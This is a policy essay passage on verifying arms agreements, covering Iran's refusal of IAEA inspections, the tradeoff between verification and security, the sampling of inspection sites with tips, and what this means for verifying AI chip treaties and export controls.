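Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States joined in, and the two countries bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. A second war began in February 2026.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that by mid-November Iran had kept IAEA inspectors out of its main nuclear sites for more than sixteen months. The agency does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. With further enrichment, that could be enough for up to ten weapons.

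Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites. The agency had no inspectors there, so this finding presumably rests largely on satellite pictures. These are much less useful for finding the uranium, because it would fit on a few lorries.

Iranian officials have given several reasons for refusing access. In December 2025 the country's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, objected that no rules existed for inspecting bombed sites and refused requests that would "complete the enemy's operations" (Tawfeeq, 2025, *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*). In November 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. He ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was over for good.

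Iran's mission in Vienna accepted that the information might help the inspections but said it would certainly be used for further attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's Arabic report *إيران*. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the board that Iran would not accept being bombed while also facing demands for unrestricted access, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iran would judge each request separately and reconsider which inspectors to admit, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. Najafi also pointed to reported American rewards for information about Iran's nuclear sites and scientists.

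These statements are not evidence that any inspector spied, but an honest inspector's report could still reveal the uranium's location to the countries that had bombed Iran. The IAEA reports to a board of 35 governments, including the United States, and the news agency AFP saw the November report before the board had met to discuss it.

But a government hiding uranium for a bomb would make the same objection. The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has kept its material out of weapons, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Between the start of the second war and November, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant.

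### When verification reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this conflict is the main reason arms agreements are so rare. A state will not limit its weapons, or give up something in return for another state's limits, unless it can check that the other state is complying. But an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see where the inspected state's forces are and how to attack them.

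In simplified form, let *V* be the least access that would verify an agreement and *S* the most that the inspected state can allow without putting itself in danger. The two sides can agree only if

*V* ≤ *S*.

If *V* is greater than *S*, the two sides cannot agree even if both would keep to the terms. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq after the Gulf War, where UNSCOM had to study the security services that hid the weapons in order to find them, but those services also protected Saddam Hussein. Spying under cover of inspection lowers *S*, because the host must assume that each visit reveals more than its stated purpose requires.

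This argument is hard to test on a particular refusal, because only the host knows how much danger it is in. Iraq complained about its sovereignty while it was concealing a biological weapons programme that UNSCOM did not fully uncover until 1995. A state with a real security concern may also be violating the agreement.

Managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but limits what they can see, is a partial solution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. During Soviet-American missile inspections, according to Baker, the host put soft covers over the warheads, escorted the visitors and checked their equipment. An equipment check might have exposed antennas like those reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's equipment.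 The inspectors could test whether the host had tampered with their instruments.

In a data centre, managed access would work fairly well for counting chips. The operator could cover the tenants' names and turn off the screens, then let inspectors pick servers at random and test them. It would work less well for finding out who uses the chips, because inspectors would need evidence from the customer list, which the operator wants to keep secret. One option would be a program that reads the accounts and reports only whether Chinese companies have more computing power than the rule allows. Both sides would have to trust the program, and the inspectors would still need a way to check the accounts.

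### Choosing 25 sites out of 500

A simple example shows how much a tip can help. Suppose that inspectors are responsible for 500 data centres, of which 10 are breaking the rules, and can visit 25 a year. If they choose at random, they can expect to reach

25 × 10 ÷ 500 = 0.5 violators.

They have about a 40% chance of reaching at least one.

Now suppose that an intelligence agency gives them a list of 50 suspects, 6 of which really are violators. If they choose their 25 visits at random from this list, they can expect to reach

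25 × 6 ÷ 50 = 3 violators,

and have about a 99% chance of reaching at least one. The list is six times as good as random choice even though 44 of its 50 names are wrong, because 12% of the sites on it are violators, compared with 2% of all the sites.

False tips lower that percentage:

| How inspectors choose | Sites to choose from | Violators among them | Violators reached in 25 visits, on average |
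|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 500 | 10 | 0.5 |
| From the original list | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| From the list plus 50 false tips | 100 | 6 | 1.5 |
| From the list plus 250 false tips | 300 | 6 | 0.5 |
| From a poor list | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| From a list of planted tips | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A violator could plant false tips, perhaps by having brokers accuse its honest competitors. Enough false tips would make the list no better than choosing inspection targets at random. A list of only planted names would be worse, because inspectors choosing at random would sometimes visit a violator.

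The agency can also use the visits to test its sources. If the original list really contains 6 violators, 25 visits have only about a 1% chance of missing them all, so a year without a discovery would be a good reason to doubt the sources. This assumes that the inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding nothing rises to about 17%. If replicas fool them every time, the agency can't judge its tips by a lack of discoveries.

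Inspectors who visit only listed sites leave the other four violators with nothing to fear. They could instead make 20 visits from the list and 5 at random among the remaining 450 sites. On average they would then reach

(20 × 6 ÷ 50) + (5 × 4 ÷ 450) ≈ 2.44 violators.

The five random visits would find very little, and making them would mean catching about one fewer violator every two years. But they help protect informants. If every visit followed a tip, any company that was inspected would know that someone had informed on it.

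### From uranium to chips

Baker drew on this history to consider treaties that would limit the training of AI models on large numbers of specialized chips, and concluded that governments could reduce most of the foreseeable difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. They would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' data. They would also have to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

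Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear power plants are, and the two superpowers told each other where they based their nuclear missiles, so asking governments for a list of large data centres may be reasonable. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear sites. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

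*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting forbidden data centres or training. Five require little or no help from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three depend on the country granting access, and two on features of the chips. The paper recommends combining methods because each has weaknesses. For example, a government could hide a data centre inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, but customs data might still show the chips arriving.

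Nuclear inspectors similarly use outside information to choose a site, then visit it to confirm the suspicion. Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding secret nuclear sites, and thinks the IAEA mainly contributes findings that other countries will believe.

American export controls have no independent inspector. BIS belongs to the same government that writes the rules, intercepts communications and hides trackers in servers. A one-way rule like UNMOVIC's would do little to reassure Malaysia, because the inspector already works for the United States. Moving intelligence specialists into BIS, as Chung proposed, would help it choose sites but give hosts more reason to suspect its inspectors. Iraq, North Korea and Iran had all promised not to build nuclear weapons, but Malaysia has no treaty with the United States that makes a Chinese company's remote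 use of American chips a violation.

AI chips are also easier to move than Iraq's nuclear equipment was. The Iraqis needed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles to move their calutron equipment, and they were caught. The 758 H100s that exceed BIS's remote-access threshold fit into 95 servers weighing about 12 tonnes, which one large lorry could carry away within the 24 hours' notice that the IAEA often gives. The IAEA can space its visits according to how long it would take to turn diverted material into a bomb, typically one, three or twelve months. But a customer might rent chips, train a model and leave within a few weeks.

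Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips are neither, and removing them leaves nothing like the particles found at Turquzabad. An inspector may find power cables and cooling pipes in an empty server room, but these could have served any computer. The computing leaves only the trained model and records, such as job logs, that the operator can delete. The pattern that researchers found in DeepSeek's models was a kind of physical trace, but they could look for it only because the company had published the weights.

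Chips are easier to inventory than uranium. Attestation can identify each chip, while inspectors have to measure a batch of uranium and then put seals or cameras on the container. But to verify what customers did with the chips, governments would have to require operators to keep usage records from the start, in a form the operators could not secretly alter.
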